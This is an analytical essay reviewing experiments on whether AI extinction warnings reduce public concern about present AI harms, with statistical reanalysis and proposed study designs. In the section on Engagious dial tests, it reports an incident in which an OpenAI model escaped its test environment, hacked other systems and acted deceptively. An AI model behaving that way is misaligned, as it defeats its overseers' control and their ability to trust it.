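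Participants gave their ratings minutes after reading, when the effect of a message is usually near its strongest. How quickly the effect fades varies a lot. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment with 2,588 people in which 32% of the effect of a single message remained after a week. With three messages, 83% remained, although three messages were no more persuasive initially. After eight weeks this advantage had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. But *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an older experiment in which news stories for and against regulating hog farms produced a 24.1 percentage point gap in support, which was 25.2 points three weeks later.

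Asking immediately also avoids losing participants. In one experiment that *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* reviews, only about half of the sample completed the follow-up. A single sitting is the sensible way to test whether a new fear instantly weakens an old one, but it can't detect displacement that builds up slowly, for example if months of coverage teach people to think of "AI risk" as meaning extinction. The University of Zurich announced in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that awareness of present threats "persists" when people see apocalyptic warnings, but the experiments covered only a few minutes. In the same release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

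The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but they did not represent the whole population. People who earn money from online surveys probably know more about AI than average, and some may already see it as a threat to their income. This is a bigger problem for the average ratings than for the estimated effect of the headlines. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the effect on participants, which would be wrong for other people only if they respond differently. But whether participants rate bias as more likely than extinction depends directly on whom researchers recruit.

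By February 2024, when the fieldwork took place, warnings about extinction had been in the news for most of a year, so many people in the control group had presumably heard them. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five additional headlines. If the 2023 coverage had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

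Public opinion has also changed since then. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A new warning may have less effect on people who are already frightened. On the other hand, if people can only worry about so much and had not reached that limit in 2024, warnings might now displace concern about present harms even though they didn't then. Repeating Study 3 would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

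### Why the experiments could not test limited attention

A story about extinction can change a reader's concern about bias in two ways. It can do so directly, through what it makes the reader think. It can also do so indirectly, by taking the place of a story about bias that the person would otherwise have read. Let *c* be the direct effect of one extinction story on concern about bias, *b* the amount by which reading one story about bias raises that concern, and *s* the average number of bias stories that a person misses for each extinction story they read. The total effect of an extinction story is then

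*T* = *c* − *s* × *b*.

In the Zurich experiments, the control group read nothing, so the warnings did not replace any other story. *s* is therefore zero, and the comparison with the control group measures only *c*. But *T* can be negative even when *c* is zero. Suppose each bias story raises concern about bias by 0.1 points, and people miss one bias story for every two extinction stories they read. Each extinction story would then leave that concern 0.05 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Twenty would lower it by one point if the effects added up, though they probably wouldn't.

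The present-harms group gives some idea of *b* because its members read five stories about present harms. If such stories barely change concern, missing them can't reduce it much. The value of *s* is unknown and could be negative, since a story about extinction might lead someone to read more about AI in general, including about bias.

The comparison between the existential-risk group and the present-harms group is closer to what critics fear, because it measures the effect of reading five stories about extinction instead of five about present harms. But the researchers made that substitution, so the comparison can't show how often editors or readers would make it.

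Hoes and Gilardi's questions about present harms are a second obstacle. Even if the warnings had made participants stop thinking about bias, the questions would have reminded them of it. The climate surveys conducted during the pandemic had the same limitation. Behavioral Scientist's *What's True, and Fake, About the Facebook Effect* makes the general point that people can change how important they think an issue is to politics without changing their position on it.

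The experiments can detect a direct loss of concern. They are especially well suited to detecting a comparison effect, in which bias looks minor beside extinction, because participants judged present harms straight after reading about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals and says that questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention remain open. Those questions do remain open, but so does the question of how warnings affect individuals' attention.

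### An experiment that would test attention

To test the idea of limited attention, researchers would have to let stories compete. Santia, Pingree and colleagues (2022), in *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience in a News Portal*, came close to this, although their subject was not AI. They built a news website and ran a 12-day experiment on it, randomly varying how many real, current stories on three topics each participant came across. For two other topics, they changed how high stories ranked in a sidebar of trending or recommended items. Both changes affected which issues people considered important. A sidebar that emphasised anti-Black racism also made people, especially Republicans, consider immigration more important. Attention to one issue can evidently raise the importance of a related one, so an experiment on AI should be able to detect both increases and decreases in concern.

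A version for the distraction hypothesis could work like this:

1. Researchers ask several thousand people to name, in their own words, the most important problems with AI.
2. For two weeks, the participants use a news website and open whatever they like, while the site records what they read. A computer randomly gives each person one of three versions. The *ordinary* version has stories about AI's present harms and none about extinction. The *added* version has the same stories about present harms, but extinction stories replace some of the sports news. In the *swapped* version, extinction stories replace some of the stories about present harms.
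3. One week and six weeks later, researchers repeat the open question before mentioning any particular risk. Only then do they ask for ratings like those in the Zurich studies.

If people with the added version open fewer stories about present harms than people with the ordinary version, the extinction stories are drawing readers away. If they open just as many, readers' limited attention is not causing the problem, at least on a site like this. The swapped version shows what happens to public concern if editors replace stories about present harms with extinction stories. The open question doesn't remind anyone of bias or deepfakes, so the answers can show whether people are paying less attention to them.

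Researchers could also require some participants to read particular stories, which would show whether people who choose to read about extinction from AI respond differently from people who have to. *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan media, combines free choice and forced exposure for a similar reason.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If only a quarter of participants opened the extinction stories, the average direct effect would be about a quarter of the effect on those who read them. Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many people, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Some participants would also drop out before the last survey. A cheaper version would show people ten headlines in one sitting, let them open three, and then ask the open question. This would restore the competition between stories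 but not the weeks of exposure.

Researchers could also work with real news organisations. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* reports an experiment in which 48 mostly small American outlets published articles on approved subjects on randomly chosen dates. Over the week, Twitter discussion of the broad policy areas the articles covered rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts. If outlets published stories about AI and extinction on random dates, researchers could measure whether the number of posts about bias, deepfakes and job loss fell or rose. They would still need surveys to find out whether people became less worried about these harms.

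## What the Zurich experiments found about concern

Headlines about existential risk made participants in the Zurich experiments rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, while their ratings of present harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little. The exception was Study 2, where people who had read the headlines expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Study 3 did not reproduce that fall, though its data are still consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large loss of concern, but weaker evidence against a small one.

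### How people rated the two kinds of risk

In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3, participants on average rated present harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about equal on impact. Present harms still scored higher among people who had just read about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks, and in the University of Zurich's press release Gilardi says they are much more worried.

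The ratings support only the narrower claim that people think present harms are more *likely*. This is unsurprising, because the likelihood question asked about the next ten years and AI is already spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. A low likelihood score for extinction doesn't imply a lack of concern. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Someone who agreed with that estimate would rate extinction as unlikely but might still be very worried about it.

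"More concerned" is a reasonable description if concern is probability multiplied by damage and people think the damage would be about equal, because they should then be more concerned about the more probable risk. But the equal impact scores are hard to take literally. Participants rated how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it occurred, and few people can really believe that the end of humanity would be about as significant as a wave of job losses. The scale stops at 10, so someone who gives job losses an 8 can put extinction only two points higher. Some participants may also have given extinction a lower score because they didn't believe it would happen, despite the "if". AI's benefits got about the same impact score as both kinds of risk, which suggests that people were rating how big an outcome would be, not how much they feared it.

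These problems matter less for the test of whether warnings distract people from present harms, which compares groups that answered the same questions. The average ratings alone can't show whether warnings have this effect, because people could become much less concerned about present harms after a warning and still rate them above catastrophe, as they did before.

### What the headlines changed

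The table gives the difference in average ratings between people who read existential-risk headlines and people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi report the effects and both p-values, but no confidence intervals for the effects. The intervals in the last column are approximate, calculated from their rounded figures.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Raw p | Adjusted p | Calculated 95% interval |
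|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 | 0.08 to 0.48 at widest |
| Capability | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.42 at widest |
| Capability | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| **Present harms** | | | | | |
| Capability | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.31 at widest |
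| Capability | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 at widest |
| Impact | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

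The calculation uses the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For impact in Study 3, the estimate is 0.11 and the p-value is 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 / 0.76, or about 0.15. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives −0.18 to 0.40. Rounding makes the last digit unreliable. Where the published p-value is 0.00, the exact value could be anything below 0.005, so the table gives the widest interval that would fit.

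The headlines did raise the capability ratings for existential risks slightly. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the participants moving up one step on the five-point scale while everyone else stayed put. The evidence on the ten-point scale is weaker. If people treated the steps on both scales as evenly spaced, a rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale would correspond to about 0.56 on the ten-point scale, well above the 0.31 in Study 3. The interval for the ten-point scale includes 0.56, so the two results are compatible.

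The article does not estimate how the headlines affected ratings of the likelihood and impact of existential risks. This gap matters because the headlines may not have raised those ratings, in which case there was no new fear that could have reduced concern about present harms.

Six of the seven effects on concern about present harms are increases and one is a decrease. Three of the increases and the decrease are statistically significant by their raw p-values, but only the increase in Study 1 remains significant after adjustment.

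The capability ratings look more like generalisation than displacement. For each point the headlines added to the rating for existential risks, they added 0.64 points to the rating for present harms in Study 1 and a little under half a point on either scale in Study 3. But this need not mean that people became more worried about present harms. Someone who has just read that AI might wipe out humanity could sensibly conclude that it is powerful enough to write convincing propaganda, without becoming more worried about it. And since the control group read nothing, any news about AI might have had a similar effect.

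Ratings for existential risks also rose more than ratings for present harms, so the gap between them narrowed. The two effects differed by 0.10 points in Study 1, and by 0.13 and 0.17 points on the two scales in Study 3. These differences are small and may be partly noise. Still, they show how concern about present harms could grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to concern about catastrophe, which would matter if people had to choose between the two.

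### What the results near zero rule out

In Study 3, the results for capability (on the ten-point scale), likelihood and impact are all close to zero. The lower end of each interval matters most for the distraction hypothesis, because it is the largest fall in concern that fits the data reasonably well. It is −0.11 for capability and −0.18 for both likelihood and impact. The average would fall by 0.18 if 18 people in every 100 lowered their answer by one point. So Study 3 is enough to reject the idea that five frightening headlines lower people's ratings of present harms by half a point.

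A better comparison is with how much the headlines raised the ratings for existential risks. If all the new concern about catastrophe had replaced concern about present harms, the capability rating for present harms would have fallen by about 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. The interval goes no lower than −0.11, so at most about a third of the rise could have replaced concern about present harms, although this treats the 0.31 as exact, which it isn't. On the five-point scale, the whole interval is above zero, which excludes any fall. The same reasoning is much weaker for likelihood and impact, because it would have to use the 0.31 from a different question.

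Study 3 is less precise than its size suggests. With 1,200 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.10 if answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The published figures imply standard errors of about 0.13 for likelihood and 0.15 for impact. The impact estimate is hardly more precise than Study 2's, although Study 2 had 1,800 fewer participants and asked each about only one present harm. The article doesn't give the spread of the answers or the number of people behind each estimate, so it is hard to tell why.

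An overall rating for present harms can also hide changes in opposite directions. Warnings about extinction might make job loss seem more serious and biased software less serious, and these changes could cancel out. A critic who cares mainly about discrimination would want to see the effect on each statement separately.

### The conflict over impact

In Study 2, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points, the largest effect in either direction that Hoes and Gilardi report on a ten-point scale. In Study 3, three weeks later, the estimate was a rise of 0.11. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, with an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.94. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap this large would occur only about one time in a hundred. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a real difference, because this pair was singled out for its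 large gap. The two likelihood estimates, 0.36 and 0.07, also differ, but chance could easily explain that.

Several things could have caused the conflict over impact.

Half of the participants in Study 2 lived in the UK, while everyone in Study 3 lived in the US. This is unlikely to fully explain the different results, even if the warnings made present harms seem less important only to British readers. If the Americans in Study 2 had reacted like those in Study 3, the British average would have had to fall by about 0.95 points to produce the overall effect of −0.42. That is three times as large as the effect on the capability rating for existential risks in Study 3. Even if the Americans' average had fallen by 0.18, the lowest value in the Study 3 interval, the British average would still have had to fall by 0.66.

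**The number of statements.** Participants in Study 2 rated one random statement, which adds noise compared with rating them all but shouldn't push the average up or down. The longer list in Study 3 could still have mattered, because even people in the control group had to consider every existential risk on it, many of them before they had finished rating present harms. If thinking about extinction makes bias look minor, the questions may have had that effect on the control group too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. I think this is the most interesting of the possible explanations, because it would mean that Study 2 was the better test of a comparison effect.

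If the headlines had no effect on concern about present harms, the probability that at least one of seven independent tests would give a p-value below 0.005 is about 3%, and among 69 tests it is about 29%. The fall in Study 2 would therefore be a rather surprising fluke among the seven tests of distraction, but not among all 69 tests that Hoes and Gilardi ran. Chance could also have exaggerated a real but small effect. A true fall of 0.15 points would be just about compatible with both studies if Study 2 overestimated the fall and Study 3 underestimated it.

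In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction thought present harms were more likely but less important, plausibly because the headlines made AI seem more dangerous in general and also made its everyday failures look small by comparison. The two changes would roughly cancel for anyone who multiplies likelihood by impact. If a typical control participant rated present harms 7 on both scales, the product would be 49, and after the changes in Study 2 it would be 7.36 × 6.58, or about 48. But it is easy to explain a result after seeing it, and a comparison effect should also have appeared in Study 3 unless the longer list masked it.

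Averaging the two impact estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from about −0.35 to 0.06. That interval is probably too narrow, because the method assumes both studies measured the same effect, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt that assumption. I think the impact question remains open. The likelihood and capability results are much more reassuring.

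### Why adjusting for many tests favours "no distraction"

The fall in Study 2 is statistically significant before adjustment (p < 0.005) but narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold afterwards (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi therefore describe it as "a trend toward decreased impact" rather than a significant case of distraction.

Adjusting p-values for multiple tests reduces the risk of reporting effects that aren't real. But this paper's title claims that an effect is absent, so the error to guard against is missing a real effect, and adjustment makes that more likely by raising the p-values. In principle, a team could make almost any modest effect non-significant by testing enough other hypotheses alongside it.

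The number of tests to correct for is a matter of judgement. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If it were applied only to the seven comparisons that concern distraction, the fall in Study 2 would still be significant, with an adjusted p-value below 0.035, and so would the rise in capability in Study 1. The results would then include one significant effect in each direction, on different questions.

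Hoes and Gilardi published the raw p-values next to the adjusted ones, so anyone can make this calculation. The adjustment also removed the significance of two rises that would have helped their case, one in likelihood in Study 2 and one in capability on the five-point scale in Study 3.

Neither kind of p-value can establish that an effect is absent. An *equivalence test* is designed for this. Researchers decide on the smallest fall in concern that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes a fall of that size. If the threshold had been 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, all three ten-point ratings in Study 3 would have passed, since their intervals had lower ends of −0.11, −0.18 and −0.18, but the impact rating in Study 2 would have failed badly. If it had been 0.1 points, none of these ratings would have passed. The threshold has to be chosen before the data are seen,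 because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer.

### How far the title goes

Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. They end their results by reporting no "consistent evidence" that existential-risk narratives "systematically distract" from prioritising immediate harms. In the discussion, they say exposure to the narratives does not reduce concern for immediate harms. Their title says the narratives "do not distract".

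The first statement is accurate, but it would be true whether the warnings never reduced concern or reduced it in some circumstances, for example when people judge how important a harm is and have not already considered a long list of catastrophes. The title excludes the second possibility, which the data leave open. The title also covers more than individual opinion, the only thing the experiments measured.

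Hoes and Gilardi still have a decent case for the stronger reading. If the critics' complaint were true as stated, concern about present harms should have fallen more or less across the board, but it fell in only one of seven comparisons. That fall was in Study 2, and Hoes and Gilardi then ran a larger study partly to see whether the results would hold up. Whatever people had just read, they also rated present harms above existential risks on capability and likelihood. These ratings fit fairly well with the University of Zurich's press release, which says that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and take both seriously. In the release, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

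Judging by the experiments, a few stories about extinction probably don't make people stop caring about deepfakes and job loss. The evidence is split on the weaker complaint that such stories make present harms seem less important by comparison, with one study supporting it and one contradicting it.

### Whether present harms distract from catastrophe

People who warn of extinction sometimes make the opposite complaint, that attention to smaller problems with today's systems distracts people from the larger danger. Hoes and Gilardi plot how the present-harms group and the control group rated existential risks in Study 3, but the article gives no estimate or p-value for the difference.

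Reading about present harms may not affect belief in extinction risk the way that warnings about extinction affect concern about present harms. A system that could destroy humanity could presumably also put people out of work, so a warning about the first gives readers a reason to believe in the second. The effect of reading about a present harm is harder to predict. Someone who reads about a biased hiring tool may conclude that AI is too crude to threaten the species, and rate extinction as less likely. Or they may conclude that companies cannot control even their present products, and rate it as more likely. A fall in the perceived likelihood of extinction would be informative for both camps, since it would show that attention to one AI risk can reduce concern about another, even if the reduced concern is about extinction rather than present harms.

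### Replications and comments

No replication or published reanalysis of the experiments appears to exist as of December 2026, and scholars have written little about them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the finding a few sentences and calls the distraction question "contested". It sets the Zurich result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. The two are compatible, since the argument is about institutions and the Zurich result is about individuals.

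According to the review, the Zurich experiments increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about current harms. This summary closely follows the abstract and omits the fall in perceived impact in Study 2. Readers who know the experiments only from such summaries will think the results were more uniform than they were.

Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so a reanalysis would be easy. The most useful first step would be to split the impact result in Study 2 by country. If the fall was about the same size among British and American participants, nationality can't explain why it didn't appear in Study 3. The next step would be to look at each present harm separately in Study 3 and check whether the headlines had more effect on the statements participants happened to see first, before the list of catastrophes could influence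 the control group. If perceived impact fell for those early statements but not for later ones, the conflict between the two studies would largely disappear, and the comparison effect would look real.

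## Which AI risks people put first when they must choose

When people have to choose between AI risks, they tend to put jobs and children ahead of human extinction. Nobody has yet shown whether a warning about extinction changes that choice. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports only ratings, and a person can rate a harm as highly as before but want a smaller share of money or effort to go to it.

### How a priority can fall when concern does not

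Suppose someone rates their concern about biased software at 8 out of 10 and their concern about extinction at 4. After reading a warning about extinction, they raise that rating to 6 and keep bias at 8. A survey of ratings would show no sign that the warning distracted them from bias. But if a government divided its effort in proportion to the ratings, the share for bias would drop from 8/12, or 67%, to 8/14, or 57%. To keep the old share, the rating for bias would have to rise to 12, above the scale's maximum of 10.

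If *b* is the rating for present harms and *e* the rating for existential risks, the share for present harms is *b* / (*b* + *e*). It falls whenever *e* grows by a larger percentage than *b*. This happened to the average capability ratings in the third Zurich study, because the headlines added more points to the lower rating. The change was probably tiny. If the ratings had started at 7 for present harms and 5 for existential risks on the ten-point scale, the published effects would have cut the share from 58.3% to 57.3%.

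A smaller share doesn't have to mean less effort. In the example, total concern rose from 12 points to 14. If total effort grew at the same rate, bias would get exactly as much as before. The drop to 57% is a loss only if total effort is fixed. A legislature's time is more or less fixed within a session, but a government that takes AI more seriously can hire more inspectors. The order of the two risks also stays the same in the example, so asking which one matters more wouldn't reveal the shift.

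Hoes has described the ratings as priorities. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her announcement of the paper, where she wrote that people "consistently prioritize current threats". But the ratings didn't measure what participants thought should come first. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some forced choices by having participants rank risks by impact and, starting in Study 2, by likelihood. They don't report the results in the article, and they dropped the rankings from Study 3. Comparing the rankings across groups would be worthwhile, although a ranking by impact isn't quite a ranking of priorities. Someone can think that extinction would have the largest impact and still want the government to deal with job losses first.

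### Extinction as "the very highest priority"

How important people consider extinction depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In a sample of 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

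These were different people, surveyed almost two years apart, but many people in the first sample also gave inconsistent answers. People readily call something the highest priority when they don't have to give anything up for it. The median participant put the chance of extinction at 5% and thought it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. For 71.4% of participants, the required chance was higher than their own estimate, so by their own standard extinction should not come first. Since 62.7% had agreed that it should, at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves.

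Participants also disagreed more about extinction's rank than about any other issue's, with a standard deviation of 2.73 places, so a fair number of them probably put it at or near the top.

Coleman and colleagues then ran two experiments to see whether changing people's beliefs would change their priorities. Participants said how they would allocate limited resources between extinction risks and five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritising the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritising extinction risks), rather than dividing up a sum.

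In the first experiment, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median chance that participants required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Their priorities hardly changed, with an average score of 0.64 compared with 0.54 in the control group (95% interval for the difference: about −0.07 to 0.27).

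In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training, but the two groups' average priority scores were nearly identical, at −0.69 and −0.68.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, warning about extinction might do little to make people prioritize it. That would also count against the distraction hypothesis, since a warning could change what people believe about AI without taking resources from anything else.

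The control groups in the two experiments, run two months apart, scored 0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale. Chance can't explain a gap of 1.22 points between groups of this size. One possible reason is that everyone in the first experiment had just considered a risk that would kill the entire world population, while people in the second had only estimated probabilities. If so, what people have just been thinking about can shift their priorities a good deal, and a news story might do the same.

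Neither experiment tested whether people prioritize AI catastrophe over AI's present harms. Someone who ranks healthcare above extinction could still rank extinction above biased software.

### Whether the same people hold both worries

People who worry about AI catastrophe also tend to worry about present AI harms, which is one reason to doubt that the two concerns compete. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, in which 403 American participants rated their concern about 16 AI issues. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Misinformation ranked first and superintelligence 13th, although many of the middle ratings were too close to rank reliably.

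Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli found a similar link in Germany (*Understanding support for AI regulation*, 2025). They used telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023, the month after the public statement on extinction, to build a Bayesian network, which models which answers help to predict others. The model estimates that 55.8% of people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable. The figure was 39.8% for the whole sample and 18.8% for people who strongly disagreed that AI would spread misinformation.

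In the network diagram, one arrow runs from fear of uncontrollable AI to concern about misinformation. The arrows represent only statistical dependence in a single round of interviews, and such data often fit a model with an arrow reversed just as well. People defending warnings about catastrophe therefore can't use this arrow to show that the fear causes the concern.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023 to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Concerns of the same type were the most closely correlated. Among voters, the perceived impact of an AI takeover of government had a correlation of 0.74 with that of civilisational collapse and 0.66 with that of extinction. The correlation between terrorist attacks with biological or chemical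 weapons and attacks with AI weapons was 0.71. Some concerns of different types were also linked, with voters who thought catastrophic risks likely also tending to expect an AI-driven financial meltdown.

Voters and experts both considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Participants in the Zurich studies, however, rated the impact of existential risks and present harms about the same. The wording of the rating scales may explain the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which gives people a reason to reserve the top rating for something like extinction.

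Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey saw each risk on a separate page and could give all 18 the maximum score, so they never had to trade one off against another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that policymakers should balance their efforts across all types of risk, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate".

Correlations also can't show how a message changes people's concerns. Suppose Anna rates her concern about extinction and bias at 8 each, and Ben rates his at 3 each. A warning then raises each person's concern about extinction by one point and lowers their concern about bias by one point, which puts Anna at 9 and 7 and Ben at 4 and 2. The two concerns are still perfectly correlated, although the warning has displaced some of their concern about bias.

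In a small experiment within the Clearer Thinking survey, half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each issue, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. takes this as a sign that extra detail does little to frighten people. The experiment did not test whether reading about one issue reduces concern about another, because both groups read about all 16 issues.

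### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose, but between messages. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They used *maximum difference scaling*, a polling method that works as follows:

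1. The researchers write a set of messages of similar length. Here there were 18, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.
2. Each respondent sees four messages chosen at random and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
3. The respondent repeats this with new sets of four. With 15 questions, each person saw each message a little over three times on average.
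4. The researchers turn the choices into a score for each message. The simplest score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. It runs from −1 to 1.
5. They average the scores of the messages on each theme.

Researchers learn a lot from each answer with this method. If someone picks A as the best and D as the worst of A, B, C and D, the researchers know that person's preference in five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. The method also prevents people from rating everything highly.

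Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while respondents more often rejected those about inequality and mental health. So a theme about catastrophe seems to have done better than two themes about present harms, which doesn't fit well with the conclusion that people respond only to what is concrete and close to their own lives.

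Each theme had only three messages, so a single clumsy one can also lower the theme's average a lot. A line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

A low score shows only that a message did worse than the others. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so under the simple scoring rule the scores balance out around zero. Some messages would have scored below zero even if all 18 had made people want to protest.

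The test is not evidence for or against displacement, because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether reading about extinction changed anyone's concern about jobs, and they had no comparison group that saw no extinction messages. These messages could score equally low as a reason to sign a petition whether they lowered or raised concern about jobs. Weak appeal also doesn't make a message harmless, since many people will spend time reading about extinction even if they do nothing about it.

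After more than two years of prominent warnings, people still found jobs and children better reasons to act than extinction, so the warnings had evidently not displaced those two concerns. Without a similar test from before 2023, though, we can't tell whether their lead over extinction had shrunk.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, another works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But Seismic had already published a report that identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the team present the test as validation of their argument. They also wrote the messages, and someone who believed in extinction messages might have written better ones.

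### From present problems to future ones

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research company Engagious recommends that campaigners use a message covering both kinds of risk instead of choosing one. It held two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction while they listened to a script.

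The script that worked best began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. Next it described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its restricted test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. It then turned to catastrophe and ended with proposals for regulation.

The first round's script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second round's script replaced those warnings with the incident. Engagious reports that this change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

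This suggests that people can take in both kinds of risk in one sitting, and that an example of something that has already happened makes catastrophe more believable. The evidence is weak, however, because Engagious gives no sample size, describes no control group, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including a line about AI making people dumber. It also reports no version that started with catastrophe, so the tests don't show whether order matters. A script that opens with extinction might leave people just as worried about jobs, or it might make the other risks sound trivial.

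### An experiment with a fixed budget

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether catastrophe warnings change how people would divide money among AI risks. Such an experiment would combine the random assignment of the Zurich studies with a budget:

1. Researchers randomly assign people to read about extinction from AI, about AI's present harms, or about something unrelated to AI. Two more groups read both kinds of AI story, one in each order.
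2. Each participant divides 100 points of public money among several present harms, several possible AI catastrophes, and problems that have nothing to do with AI.
3. The researchers compare the average number of points that each group gives to present harms.

The option to spend on other problems is essential. If people could spend only on AI risks, any extra points for catastrophe would have to come out of present harms, and the experiment would produce displacement by design. With the option, the results could look like either of these invented cases:

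| Average points for | Unrelated reading | Warning displaces present harms | Warning draws on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's present harms | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| AI catastrophe | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Problems unrelated to AI | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| *Present harms as a share of AI spending* | *75%* | *62.5%* | *66.7%* |

Present harms get a smaller share of AI spending in both cases, but they get less money only in the first. A critic who thinks of AI policy as a single fixed budget would object to both results, while someone who just wants enough money for work on bias and deepfakes would object only to the first.

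Elga, Zhu and Griffiths used parts of this design in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, which studied how people allocate resources among several threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive all of the threats, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. People did not divide the resources in the best way. Their mistakes would matter less in an experiment on warnings, because people in every group would presumably make similar ones.

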